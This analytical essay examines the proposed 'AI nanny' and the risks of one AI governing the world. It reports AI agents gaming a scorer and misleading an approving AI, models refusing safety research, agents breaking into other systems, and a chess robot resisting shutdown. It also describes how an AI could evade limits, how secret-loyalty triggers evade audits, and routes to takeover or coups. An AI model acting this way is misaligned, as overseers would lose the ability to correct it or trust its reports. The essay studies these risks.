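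One difficulty is specifying precise goals. Goertzel's nanny must prevent technology that threatens its work, and it would have to decide whether that covers a chip factory, a mathematics seminar or a political party that wants to switch it off. A police officer fills such gaps in the law with common sense that lawmakers mostly share, but an AI would fill them with whatever its code or training supplied. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention a machine that has to satisfy people's preferences and alters their brains to make those preferences easy to satisfy. The nanny's inhibition against doing what a strong majority would oppose has the same weakness, since the nanny could obey it by changing what people oppose.

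A nanny's goals might still need less precise definition than a Friendly AI's. A machine that only shuts down large unregistered groups of chips does not need a theory of the good life. Goertzel lost much of this advantage by also giving his nanny the goal of helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought the nanny had promise, but they could not tell how much easier its goals would be to define than those of an AGI with more freedom.

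The other shared problem is keeping an AI's goals stable while it modifies itself. As an AI learns, it may replace the concepts its makers used to define its goals. Sotala and Yampolskiy repeat the example of an AI that sees nothing wrong in painlessly killing someone with a microsecond left to live, if some good comes of it. That AI would be dangerous if it could redefine millennia as seconds. A nanny with a 200-year term would similarly need fixed definitions of a year and a human being, even if many people merged with machines during its term.

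An AI could try to prove, before each change to itself, that the change would preserve its goals. Goertzel sketched a design called GOLEM that would accept only changes it expected to serve its original goal better, and would otherwise stop acting. He admitted that it needed far more computing power than anyone had. Even with enough computing power, someone would have to write the statement to be proved. Attackers have broken communication systems that cryptographers had proved secure, because the proofs rested on false assumptions about how people would use the systems. A formal statement of "does not harm human interests" would be much harder to get right than a formal statement of security.

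### Would a ban on self-improvement hold?

Goertzel replied to the objection in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), a published exchange of letters. He thought engineers could probably build a nanny well above the human level without designing it for radical self-modification, and he asked Muehlhauser why they couldn't. If the nanny hardly changes itself, its goals do not have to survive drastic changes. This is a good answer to the problem of stable goals, but it does not address the problem of precise goals. For that problem, he had advised people to get a feel for a nanny before giving it too much power.

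The answer also assumes that a nanny which barely improves can stay ahead of everyone else for 200 years. Suppose that it starts out 1,000 times as capable as anything its opponents could build in secret, and that their ability doubles every T months. Its lead then lasts for

T × log₂(1,000) ≈ 10T months.

METR recently estimated that the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months. If T is 3.6 months, the lead disappears in three years. For the lead to last 200 years, the nanny would have to slow its opponents to one doubling every 20 years, about 67 times slower than METR's rate. Task length is a poor measure of the power to police or to hide, so these figures only illustrate how quickly a fixed lead can disappear.

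A machine that controls the world's chips may be able to slow secret research 67-fold. Goertzel compared the nanny's job to that of a highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimpanzees. However, the nanny could not ban AI research, because people are supposed to use its term to learn how to make a better successor. Over two centuries they would gain, with its permission, much of the knowledge needed to build a rival.

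Goertzel's design inhibits only *rapid* changes to the nanny's intelligence, so the nanny could keep pace by improving slowly. But if its ability doubled every 20 years, it would be about 1,000 times as capable by the end of its 200-year term. It would no longer be mildly superhuman, and its goals would have had to survive ten doublings, which is the problem Goertzel hoped to avoid. Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection is therefore stronger against a nanny that serves for centuries than against one that serves for ten years.

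### Omohundro's chess robot

Another reason Muehlhauser gave to doubt the ban was that an advanced AI would try to improve itself whatever its goals were. He took this from Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in a volume that Goertzel helped to edit. Omohundro calls certain tendencies "drives" because an AI will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them.

His example is a robot with the single goal of winning as many chess games as possible against good players. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, works through what follows:

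- **Self-protection.** An unplugged robot wins no games, so it tries to prevent anyone from unplugging it. If a roboticist keeps trying, it has a reason to stop him permanently, since nothing in its goal counts against murder.
- **Protecting its goal.** It resists an engineer who wants it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.
- **Resources.** More computing power and money would help it win, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.
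- **Efficiency and self-improvement.** Better use of its hardware, and eventually a complete redesign, would bring more victories for as long as it runs.

In a nanny, the same tendencies could look like diligence. It would install more cameras, keep copies of itself in distant places and guard its instructions against tampering, all of which would help it stop rivals.

Goertzel answered that the argument was about competition, so it would not apply to a nanny without equals. But the chess robot has no competitors either. It resists because someone might unplug it, and people might try to unplug a nanny too. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro discusses competition, but says that markets and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. A self-improving AI would look for its other weaknesses without pressure from competitors.

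Goertzel made a better reply in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012). He and Muehlhauser were discussing Bostrom's later version of the argument, in which Bostrom held that some intermediate aims, such as self-preservation, would help an AI achieve a wide range of final goals, so many AIs would probably pursue them. Goertzel accepted that the aims would be useful but denied that the AIs people actually build would be likely to adopt them. A wide range of goals can still leave out many, and careful engineers do not pick goals at random. Muehlhauser answered that intelligent systems make plans instead of following fixed rules, so a superhuman AI would invent ways around any rule that obstructed its goals. In his talk, Omohundro had suggested that an AI with a built-in revulsion against changing its own code might get around it by building a separate agent to do the forbidden computing,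 or by adding a layer of software on top of its code and changing that.

Whether the nanny would evade its limits depends on whether they obstruct its goals or belong to them. Omohundro himself recommended giving AIs cooperative goals, along with laws and means of enforcement. Goertzel did put the limits among the nanny's goals, but it would still have to weigh them against the others. If V is the value it places on preventing a catastrophe, P the penalty it attaches to breaking a limit, and q the amount by which breaking the limit raises its chance of success, it breaks the limit whenever

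q × V > P.

Suppose the nanny values preventing human extinction at 8 billion units, one for each person, and the penalty for breaking a limit is 1 million units. It would then break the limit whenever doing so improved its chance of preventing extinction by more than one in 8,000. An infinite penalty would stop this, but almost anything a world police force does carries some tiny risk of crossing a limit, so the nanny could hardly act. Designers could instead write the limits as absolute rules outside the calculation, but they would then need to answer Muehlhauser's point about rules.

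In the first dialogue, Goertzel also doubted that anyone could build a highly intelligent system driven strictly by explicit goals, because pursuing them takes so much computation. He expected intelligent systems to drift away from "stupid" goals, although he admitted he could not yet define "stupid" rigorously. If he is right, a robot that would kill for chess is less likely. But the nanny needs to hold explicit goals for 200 years, so anyone who relies on drift to make other AIs safe has to explain why the nanny's limits would not drift too.

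The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did roughly what Omohundro predicted when they broke into another company's systems, apparently to learn how a test was scored. One incident does not show that most AIs would do the same.

### Power without equals

Goertzel was probably right that the corrupting effect of power is a fact about human psychology. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite experiments in which people who felt powerful tended to place less value on people with less power, ignore social norms and feel less distress at others' suffering. Evolution may have produced these habits, and an AI with a different origin need not have them. This argument applies more strongly to a system with hand-written goals, like the one Goertzel had in mind, than to models that learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

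An AI could also mistreat people without any such corruption. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that returning good for good and harm for harm works best between parties of similar power, because each can hurt the other. An AI far stronger than people might no longer gain anything by treating them well. Goertzel answered Omohundro by pointing to the nanny's lack of equals, but that lack also removes this reason to keep promises, so the nanny's goals would have to provide one.

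Goertzel's description doesn't make clear how much more intelligent the nanny would be than people. He wanted general intelligence "somewhat above the human level, but not too dramatically so", and then suggested a gap like the one between humans and apes. That may be a small gap compared with an unlimited superintelligence, but it is enormous for anyone who has to supervise the nanny. A chimpanzee can't check whether a zookeeper is following the zoo's rules. A gap that large would help the nanny catch rivals, but it would also make it much harder for people to tell whether the nanny was keeping to its limits.

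The survey includes Stuart Armstrong's proposal for a chain of supervision, in which people would check an AI slightly more capable than themselves, that AI would check a slightly more capable one, and so on up to the strongest. If each link had a 95 percent chance of judging the next correctly, and the links failed independently, a chain of ten would work about 60 percent of the time. Goertzel and his colleague Joel Pitt instead suggested a community of AGIs of similar ability that would police one another. The community could stop one that went wrong, but would not help if most of them had the same flaw. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), Goertzel and Pitt conceded that probably no method could guarantee that advanced AGI would be friendly.

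### Police without general intelligence

Turchin's remedy was to make the nanny less intelligent. The "AI police" at the third of his four levels would be made up of specialised systems that drew most of their strength from data and a government's resources. These might recognise faces, find hidden connections between people and look for signs of forbidden research. Every laboratory able to do dangerous work would have monitoring equipment. None of the systems would make broad plans of its own, so people would have a good chance of keeping control.

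In terms of the inequality above, the AI police would stay safely below H but might not exceed R. They would have to stop dangerous projects before these produced a strong AI, because afterwards they could be up against something that understood them better than they understood it. They could miss several things:

- **A new method.** Detection software learns from past cases, and nobody has yet built a superintelligence for it to learn from. If someone found a way to train one on few chips, the usual signs would be absent.
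- **Forbidden work that looks legal.** Researchers use much the same chips and code to improve a medical model as to improve a general one.
- **The people in charge.** Turchin worried about a blind spot at the centre, since an agency that watches every laboratory may not watch its own.

He also saw that a police force without advanced AI might fail to foresee new dangers, while one that adopted it would again face the problem of controlling it. When he made the proposal, in the late 2010s, narrow AI was advancing faster than general AI. General-purpose models now do much of the work that people used to build specialised systems for, so an agency that wanted the best AI for detective work would be tempted to use a general one.

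### Can developers keep today's models to their intended goals?

Developers shape today's models by repeatedly training and testing them, not by writing goals into them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that developers can correct known faults this way. Its experiments used AI agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

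For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models, training for about half an hour per attempt. A separate program tested each method on three to five benchmarks and gave it a combined score of zero unless it improved on every one. The program also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents never saw the test questions, and one further benchmark was hidden from them completely.

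The leading method for each of the ten faults also improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each to write down an idea. The agents found a better method for all seven faults on which the researchers submitted ideas, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

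A further experiment is closer to the nanny problem, because a weaker AI corrected a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts, made over about 60 hours, used only about 2,400 training examples. It scored 65 percent on an automated audit of all ten faults, against 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. But the two models were almost equally capable, at 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a very small gap compared with the one between apes and humans.

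The agents also sometimes cheated. Another AI reviewed all 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In eight, an agent had tried to mislead the AI that approved its plans, for instance by disguising a forbidden method. No detected cheat became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They warn that some faults may appear only during work lasting several days, which is still far shorter than the decades a nanny would work.

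Their approach requires a fault that someone has already identified and can measure. But Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry that AIs doing alignment research may produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other AIs notice, even if the AIs are not sabotaging anything. Researchers would then confidently release a misaligned system, which is worse than failing to find a solution and knowing it.

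Catching such errors takes judgment, which AI models still lack in this field. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and had experienced researchers discuss which of each pair was better. They estimate that human researchers would agree with the resulting labels 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and random guessing would average 50 percent. With so few pairs, guessing would do as well as the model about one time in thirty.

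The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested models for deliberate sabotage. It placed them in simulated AI laboratories as research assistants, where they could weaken safeguards or slip subtle bugs into the software that oversees other AIs. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues report no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models, though two frequently refused to help with safety research. Refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage, but a world regulator that declined lawful orders would also be outside its makers' control.

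Supervisors may be unable to follow an AI's work even when the AI is willing to help. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* notes that if models write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to follow, people could find it very difficult to tell whether the models are acting as intended. The same would apply to an AI that gave orders to millions of cameras and robots.

Tests can find faults, compare training methods and rule out an AI that misbehaves often. They are much less able to show that an AI would almost never misbehave. If a nanny passed all of 10,000 realistic tests, its testers could be 95 percent confident only that it failed less than about 3 times in 10,000. At that rate, a nanny that made a million decisions a day could fail about 300 times a day. Most of those failures might be trivial, and people could correct many of them, but some might be impossible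 to undo.

This calculation assumes that the tests resemble the job, but people could retrain or remove the AI during the tests and could not once it had the job. An AI that behaves well because people could retrain it may pass the same laboratory tests as one that shares their goals, and the difference would appear only when people could no longer do anything about it. Its makers could increase its authority gradually, perhaps starting with the data centres of one country, and learn a good deal at each stage. But people could still remove the AI at every stage except the last, so the earlier stages would not show how it behaves when they can't.

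## Who could put an AI in charge of the world, and who would control it?

To reach that last stage, somebody would have to give an AI power that nobody could take back, while other governments still had armies. Critics told Goertzel that setting up a nanny would require a world government, and he replied that it would, "sort of". He found two routes conceivable. One party could build the nanny and install it without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments could cooperate more closely than they do today. He said little about how either would go.

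### Installation by one party

A state or a company could put an AI in charge of the world if it had a decisive lead in AI and acted before anyone caught up. Its AI would have to stop every rival project, many of them in guarded data centres abroad, perhaps by breaking into their computers or corrupting their training runs. It would then have to keep those rivals from starting again. Goertzel's nanny would do this with cameras and robots all over the world, so somebody would have to install them in countries that never agreed to have them, including several with nuclear weapons.

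A superpower would start with advantages that no company has. Turchin and colleagues point out that it could combine a new AI with its secret intelligence, money and nuclear arsenal, and that the AI would not need to improve itself. Even a narrow system for calculating nuclear war scenarios might show the superpower how to strike with little risk of retaliation. They also mention slower methods. The physicist Max Tegmark has described an AI that earns a fortune and then secures its power by rigging elections or staging coups in different countries. An AI that was a brilliant negotiator might not need force if every country wanted its help in settling disputes.

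The fast version could start a war. Turchin and colleagues warn that if an AI in the United States disabled a laboratory in China, this might count as an act of war under international law. They compare such an AI to a doomsday machine, a bomb able to kill all of humanity. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn thought that building a doomsday machine could provoke other states even more than a nuclear attack would. A government that learned of an AI designed to suppress that government's projects might therefore strike first, possibly with nuclear weapons. Even the intention to build such an AI could attract foreign secret services.

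Whether a rival would really attack depends on what it expects to lose. Let p be the chance that the project will otherwise succeed, D the harm the rival expects from living under someone else's AI, q the chance that an attack stops the project, and S the cost of attacking, including retaliation. An attack is worthwhile for the rival when

q × p × D > S.

The costs below are invented, on a scale where D is 100.

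| Form of attack | Cost (S) | Chance it works (q) | Worthwhile when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by computer | 1 | 50 percent | 2 percent |
| Air strike on a data centre | 20 | 80 percent | 25 percent |
| Nuclear strike | 90 | 90 percent | Never |

On these figures, fear of retaliation prevents a nuclear strike, but sabotage begins while the project is still unlikely to succeed. A leader who expected the AI to kill everyone might put D at 200, and a nuclear strike would then seem worthwhile once p passed 50 percent. Sabotage could also escalate.

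The builder can foresee all this, and so has a reason to keep the project secret and finish it quickly. Secrecy and haste would rule out the slow, public trials that might reveal the AI's faults. If rival AIs were already well advanced, they might fight back, and Turchin and colleagues think humanity could perish in such a war or become a hostage. They consider the approach intrinsically risky and recommend looking for a better one.

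### Pivotal acts

Some people who work on AI safety have argued that one careful group may have to act alone to stop others from building dangerous AI. They call a single decisive action that does this a pivotal act. Installing an AI nanny would be a pivotal act with lasting effects. Destroying every chip factory on Earth would be a borderline case, since there may already be enough chips to build a dangerous AI.

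Andrew Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, criticized plans in which a company with a safe AGI would use it to shut down every other AGI project forcibly, even if not violently. He argued that such a plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. Outsiders come to fear the company, and people inside it start to suspect that some colleagues will not go through with the plan. If the company obtains a powerful AI, it will feel pressure to use the AI before competitors can shut the company down or defend themselves, and its leaders will struggle to prevent rash action. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggested that many people and institutions could change humanity's direction through many separate acts, which would take more coordination but would not require anyone to run such extreme risks.

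Defenders of pivotal acts, including Yudkowsky, replied that the situation was too urgent for this. In their view, AGI destroys the world by default, and once one group can build it, too many others will be able to within three months to two years. They argued that any way to prevent this without AGI would already be available, and they knew of none. They would have preferred a competent worldwide collaboration, but since none existed, the job would fall to whoever built AGI first. They also found Critch's objections too general, because even if heroic single acts rarely solve complicated problems, that rule does not help anyone recognize an exception.

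This reply holds only if people can do nothing without an AGI. The institute Yudkowsky co-founded has since drafted a treaty under which governments could ban superintelligence using inspectors and ordinary weapons, so its researchers now think something can be done if governments are willing. The urgency also doesn't answer Critch's point about fear. Even if a pivotal act were the only way to survive, a company that planned one would give its rivals a reason to hurry, leaving everyone less time.

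### Agreement among governments

If governments cooperated instead, they would first have to agree that the danger was serious enough. They would then have to pool their researchers and chips in a joint project, close competing projects and agree on the nanny's goals. Finally, each would have to let in the nanny's cameras and robots and give up the means of defying it. This last step is the hardest, because a state that kept its missiles could threaten the data centres running the nanny, but giving them up would leave it with nothing to fall back on if the nanny treated it badly.

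Turchin and colleagues compare the research part with the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider, and mention cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's proposal for an AI equivalent of CERN, the European physics laboratory. They expect a first project that brings together the best minds to be more careful than later imitators. For example, scientists on the American atomic bomb project studied whether a nuclear explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere, whereas the Soviet Union later exploded a bomb over its own troops. A project that was years ahead would also have time to work on safety.

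But CERN never asked its members to give up anything they needed for their defence. Large scientific collaborations can also be slow. The members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, signed their agreement in 2006 and are still building it. Turchin and colleagues feared in 2019 that the opportunity might be slipping away, because many large companies had their own projects and much hardware and research was openly available. Such companies now own the most capable AIs.

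They also conclude that creating a nanny may first require a united world government, and that such a government is unlikely to appear peacefully under present conditions. They suggest that most of the world might unite by agreement and then force the remaining "rogue states" to join. Alternatively, one country might gain an overwhelming military advantage from something other than advanced AI, such as nanotechnology, and use it to take over the others. That would be conquest even if the country later set up the nanny with good intentions.

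The proposal for an AI nanny is somewhat circular if the nanny needs a world government first. Governments that could agree on its goals, close their own projects and disarm could probably also enforce a ban on dangerous AI themselves. Goertzel's supporters could answer that such agreement might not last, because leaders change and each state would suspect the others of planning to cheat later. A machine that no later government could corrupt would enforce the agreement on all of them. This is a reasonable argument for a nanny, but it requires each government to trust the machine more than it trusts the others.

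In AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and colleagues at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, humanity avoids relying on one project. It delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. It also deliberately enters a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", a term adapted from the Cold War idea that neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. Here, the threat is to computing power. With so many similarly advanced developers, no party would have the decisive lead it needed to install a nanny alone.

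Even if governments agreed to put an AI in charge, their people might not accept it. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) objects that supporters of *Plan A* expect people eventually to hand power to virtuous superintelligences, but have not thought carefully about how this would happen. Torres believes that the vast majority of people do not want to hand over power, and warns that the transition could itself provoke conflict. If soldiers or officials in a nuclear state refused to accept the nanny, their government's agreement might have little effect.

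### Would a disaster make states agree?

Goertzel expected cooperation to become much easier once the world's leaders saw how dangerous the new technologies were. Turchin and colleagues likewise think most countries might give up their sovereignty to the United Nations and create a nanny after a sufficiently alarming accident, such as a computer virus that devastates infrastructure or a self-improving AI that fails spectacularly. They suggest a virus that crashed hundreds of aeroplanes into nuclear power plants might make a global ban on advanced AI possible. But they note that people don't agree on what would count as a credible alarm, and may never agree.

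Even an obvious danger may not be enough to make governments hand power to a common authority. In 1946, less than a year after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Americans wanted controls in place before they gave up their bombs, and the Soviet Union wanted them to give up the bombs first. They never agreed, and the arms race went ahead. Governments creating a nanny would face the same problem, since each would want the others to give up their most powerful AI before giving up its own.

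The American government responded mildly to smaller AI incidents in 2026. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and of the agency that regulates American capital markets. A few days later, President Trump signed the voluntary accord with the AI companies. Görgen objects that it names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. These incidents were far from a catastrophe, so they are weak evidence of what governments would do after one.

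The kind of disaster would matter too. If terrorists used an engineered virus to kill millions, many people might want a machine that could watch every laboratory. If an AI caused the deaths, they would have an obvious reason to ban powerful AI and might be less willing than before to put one in charge of the world. States could also blame one another, especially if nobody knew who had released the virus or the AI.

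### The hidden override

Even a nanny that every government had approved might secretly obey its makers. AI researchers call this a secret loyalty. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a model as secretly loyal if someone has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests and has not disclosed this. The simplest such model performs a fixed action when it receives a fixed signal. The most complex judges for itself when and how to help its master. Rule by such a nanny would be a dictatorship, and its subjects might never find out, because the nanny could present its master's orders as part of its mandate.

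A secret loyalty with a narrow trigger can be almost impossible to find by trial and error. If the trigger is a sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10¹⁶ possible sequences, and a tester who tried a million every second would need more than 300 years to try them all. In experiments on models deliberately trained to have secret loyalties, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that testing from outside usually missed the loyalty, while checks of the training data reliably found the examples used to create it.

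Goertzel gave two reasons why the danger might be manageable. One was that an override would put its owners at risk, because people who suspected them of having one might capture and torture them for the password. This might frighten some developers before the launch, but afterwards a nanny that obeyed them could protect them from almost anyone. Honest developers would face the same threat, because they could not easily prove that no password existed. If the kidnappers did get a password, the world would have a more ruthless dictator.

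His better answer was that an open, international and democratic process would reduce the chance of an override. Experts from rival countries would have strong reasons to search for each other's tricks. If checking the training data is the best defence, they would need access to all of it, which open development would provide.

A neural network gets its behaviour from training, so publishing the code would not be enough to show how the AI would behave. Inspectors would have to confirm that the published data produced the finished model, perhaps by repeating parts of the training. They would also have to make sure that nobody replaced the approved model during installation. These checks seem feasible for a joint project, but a party acting alone would have no reason to allow them.

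Openness also creates a risk that Goertzel's answer leaves out. If the complete instructions for building the nanny were public, anyone with the chips could build a copy without its limits, which is the kind of rival the nanny is supposed to prevent. The project could reveal its secrets only to inspectors from many countries, but the public would then have to trust the inspectors.

Governments could also agree on an open override and divide control of it. Suppose nine governments each held a key, and any six keys together could give the AI new orders. If each keyholder independently had a 20 percent chance of joining a plot, the chance that at least six would join would be about 0.3 percent, compared with 20 percent for a single keyholder. The protection would be much weaker if a few powerful states could bully the rest. Any four governments could also block a necessary correction. An AI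 with such an override would be a tool of human government rather than the kind of nanny Goertzel describes.

### Taking over with an AI that obeys

A small group might not need to corrupt a nanny if it could take power with an AI that it already controlled. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, compare such a coup with a takeover by AI itself, and consider it about as important but much more neglected. In both cases, humanity develops superhuman AI, which then seizes power. In an AI takeover, the AI is misaligned and seizes power for itself, while in an AI-enabled coup it seizes power for the small group that controls it.

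AI could remove an old obstacle to coups. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers, officials to run the state and engineers to keep the power on, and some of these people may refuse to help. If AI systems loyal to one person did the same jobs, their refusal would matter little. Better alignment would not prevent such a coup if "aligned" meant only that the AI did what its owner wanted.

Davidson and colleagues focus mainly on control of a single country, but they think similar methods could work for the whole world. Someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to stage a coup in the United States, or whichever country led in superhuman AI, and expand from there. This is the same route one party would take to install a nanny, except that the builder's goal is its own power. Outsiders would find it hard to tell the two apart in time, since a future dictator could also claim to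 be protecting humanity from dangerous AI.

A company might try something similar. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if one company's AI pulled far ahead of everyone else's, the police and the army might depend entirely on that company for protection against its AI. If the AI had been trained to obey the chief executive, it would only appear to serve the government. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to design weapons.

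Cotra suggests two legal remedies. Companies would have to sell any model they used internally, so that none could keep an advantage to itself, and train their models to obey the law rather than the company. An outside body would need to verify that they did both. Selling the models would spread dangerous abilities along with useful ones, so this rule could conflict with efforts to keep such abilities out of the wrong hands. The obedience rule does not have this drawback, but it would protect people less if someone had already gained control of the legislature.

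Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that seizing hard power, meaning control by military force, is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. He is writing about AIs that have escaped human control, and he worries more about poorly controlled AI in the armed forces, which could do great harm without taking over. A human group would face some of the same military obstacles, but if its leader already ran the government, it could start with an army under orders to obey him.

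*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by the pseudonymous nonplus, also gives heads of government the largest role. It estimates a chance of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8 percent. Nonplus considers these less likely chiefly because the company's own government would be well placed to notice the threat and stop it.

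The figure combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and nonplus gives wide ranges. Small changes in these estimates can greatly change the result. If a would-be ruler had to overcome four obstacles, raising the chance of overcoming each one from 50 to 60 percent would raise the plan's chance of success from about 6 to 13 percent. The estimate is therefore more useful for comparing the routes than for its exact total, and even the comparison depends on one person's judgment.

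The estimate also assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance of both being true would put the chance of a small group taking control in this scenario at about 12 percent, and would then add the chance of a small group taking control in other ways. The assumption about reliability makes the estimate especially relevant to a nanny, because people could safely install one only if they had solved much the same problem. Once they had solved it, the people controlling the AI might be more dangerous than the AI itself.

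If nonplus is right about heads of government, an agreement among the most powerful states would not remove the danger, because the same leaders would negotiate it. The draft treaty on superintelligence would at first be run by two governments. A nanny project run that way could leave fewer than 25 people in control of the future, even if every other country had signed.

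## What happens if the governing AI is wrong?

An AI governing the world would sometimes make mistakes, whoever put it in charge. Human governments often make mistakes too, and people survive most of them because somebody notices and can correct them. Under a governing AI, millions of people might notice a mistake and be unable to correct it.

### How states correct one another

When one state stagnates or ruins its economy, competition and emigration help limit the damage. Bostrom adds that other states may intervene or invade, that inventions made abroad may eventually reach the failing state, and that the example of more successful societies may inspire reform or revolution. When Deng Xiaoping began moving China towards a market economy after Mao Zedong's death, for example, he could see how well Japan and Hong Kong were doing. All of this can help a failing state even if its government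 is unwise, but only if other states exist.

If a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it, whereas the rest of the world carries on when a single state does. As Bostrom puts it, "All the eggs are in one basket." In an essay for the Cato Institute, the legal scholar Ilya Somin, who supports globalization, makes a similar objection to a world government run by people. He argues that people harmed by such a government could not "vote with their feet". He also expects voters' ignorance, already a problem in national democracies, to be worse under a world government.

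These protections can fail even in a world of many states. North Korea's government has kept most of its people poor for decades, but few of them can leave, and its nuclear weapons deter invasion. The protections also work only against mistakes that other states can survive, such as a bad economic policy. A country that released an engineered plague or an uncontrollable superintelligence could destroy its neighbours along with itself, and this is the kind of mistake that Goertzel wanted a nanny to prevent. The world would be safer from other people's superintelligences under a nanny, but it might not recover from a serious mistake by the nanny itself.

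Correction by competition is also slow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the events of the century after 1925 happen in ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. If AI speeds up technology this much, trial and error over human lifetimes will come too late for many decisions. A governing AI could react much faster, but this would help only with mistakes it recognized.

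Bostrom thinks a good singleton could reduce the danger by maintaining different societies within itself. One region might try a new kind of school or tax, and the others could copy it or avoid it. Goertzel's early picture of life under a guardian AI, with small city-states of like-minded people, would allow this. But every city-state would have the same guardian and the same list of forbidden technologies. The guardian couldn't let a region ignore the list to test whether it was wrong, because that region could then build a rival AI. The variety would also last only as long as the guardian allowed it, so it offers least protection against a bad singleton.

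### How a regime could become permanent

A mistake matters more the longer it lasts. Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, that people can no longer change from within. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines it as a drop in uncertainty about some feature of the future, which could once have turned out in many ways, only a few of which remain likely.

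The philosopher William MacAskill summarizes their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose that a government or company dominates the world and wants to preserve its constitution forever. It could proceed as follows:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it.
2. It makes every military and police robot obey the constitution, and consult the AGI when the meaning is unclear.
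3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places.
4. It reloads the original AGI from time to time to check whether the AIs now in charge have drifted from their goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. The copies protect against accidents. If a disaster had an independent 10 percent chance of destroying each of ten copies, the chance of losing all ten would be one in ten billion.

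The things that usually upset a regime might also disappear. A dominant power has no foreign enemies, and loyal robots could put down any revolt. Rulers who could choose the preferences of new people and AIs might not need to watch them, because nobody would want to rebel. Better forecasting would prevent many blunders and natural disasters. New inventions would stop causing upheavals if civilization discovered nearly everything it could. Even without a dominant power, several regimes could last side by side if defence became much easier than attack.

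Goertzel's nanny would have much of this from the start, including goals it strongly resists changing, an army of robots and no rivals. Its resistance to changing goals could help people, because a machine that preserves its goals perfectly would also preserve the instruction to leave after 200 years. But it would preserve a badly worded goal just as faithfully, and checking each new version against the original would not reveal a flaw already in the original.

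Such a regime could still end. Its constitution might include a procedure for amending or dissolving it, a human ruler might have a change of heart, or an event the AI failed to foresee might destroy the regime. Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias), doubts that any power could rule forever, because it would have to compete with alien civilizations in roughly a billion years. This is a fair point about "forever", but competition that distant would not help anyone living under a bad regime in the meantime.

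### Why dictatorships have ended

Human dictators have tried to make their rule permanent, without much success. Econlib's *What the Future Holds* summarizes the economist Bryan Caplan's account of their record in his essay "The Totalitarian Threat". Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" was defeated in war after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives.

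Caplan asks whether these regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky. He thinks they faced a dilemma. Every dictator dies, so a regime lasts only if the next leaders believe in it as firmly as the last ones did. If it cuts future leaders off from the outside world to protect that belief, it falls dangerously far behind its rivals. If it lets them learn from abroad, they may discover that other countries are richer and freer, and lose their faith.

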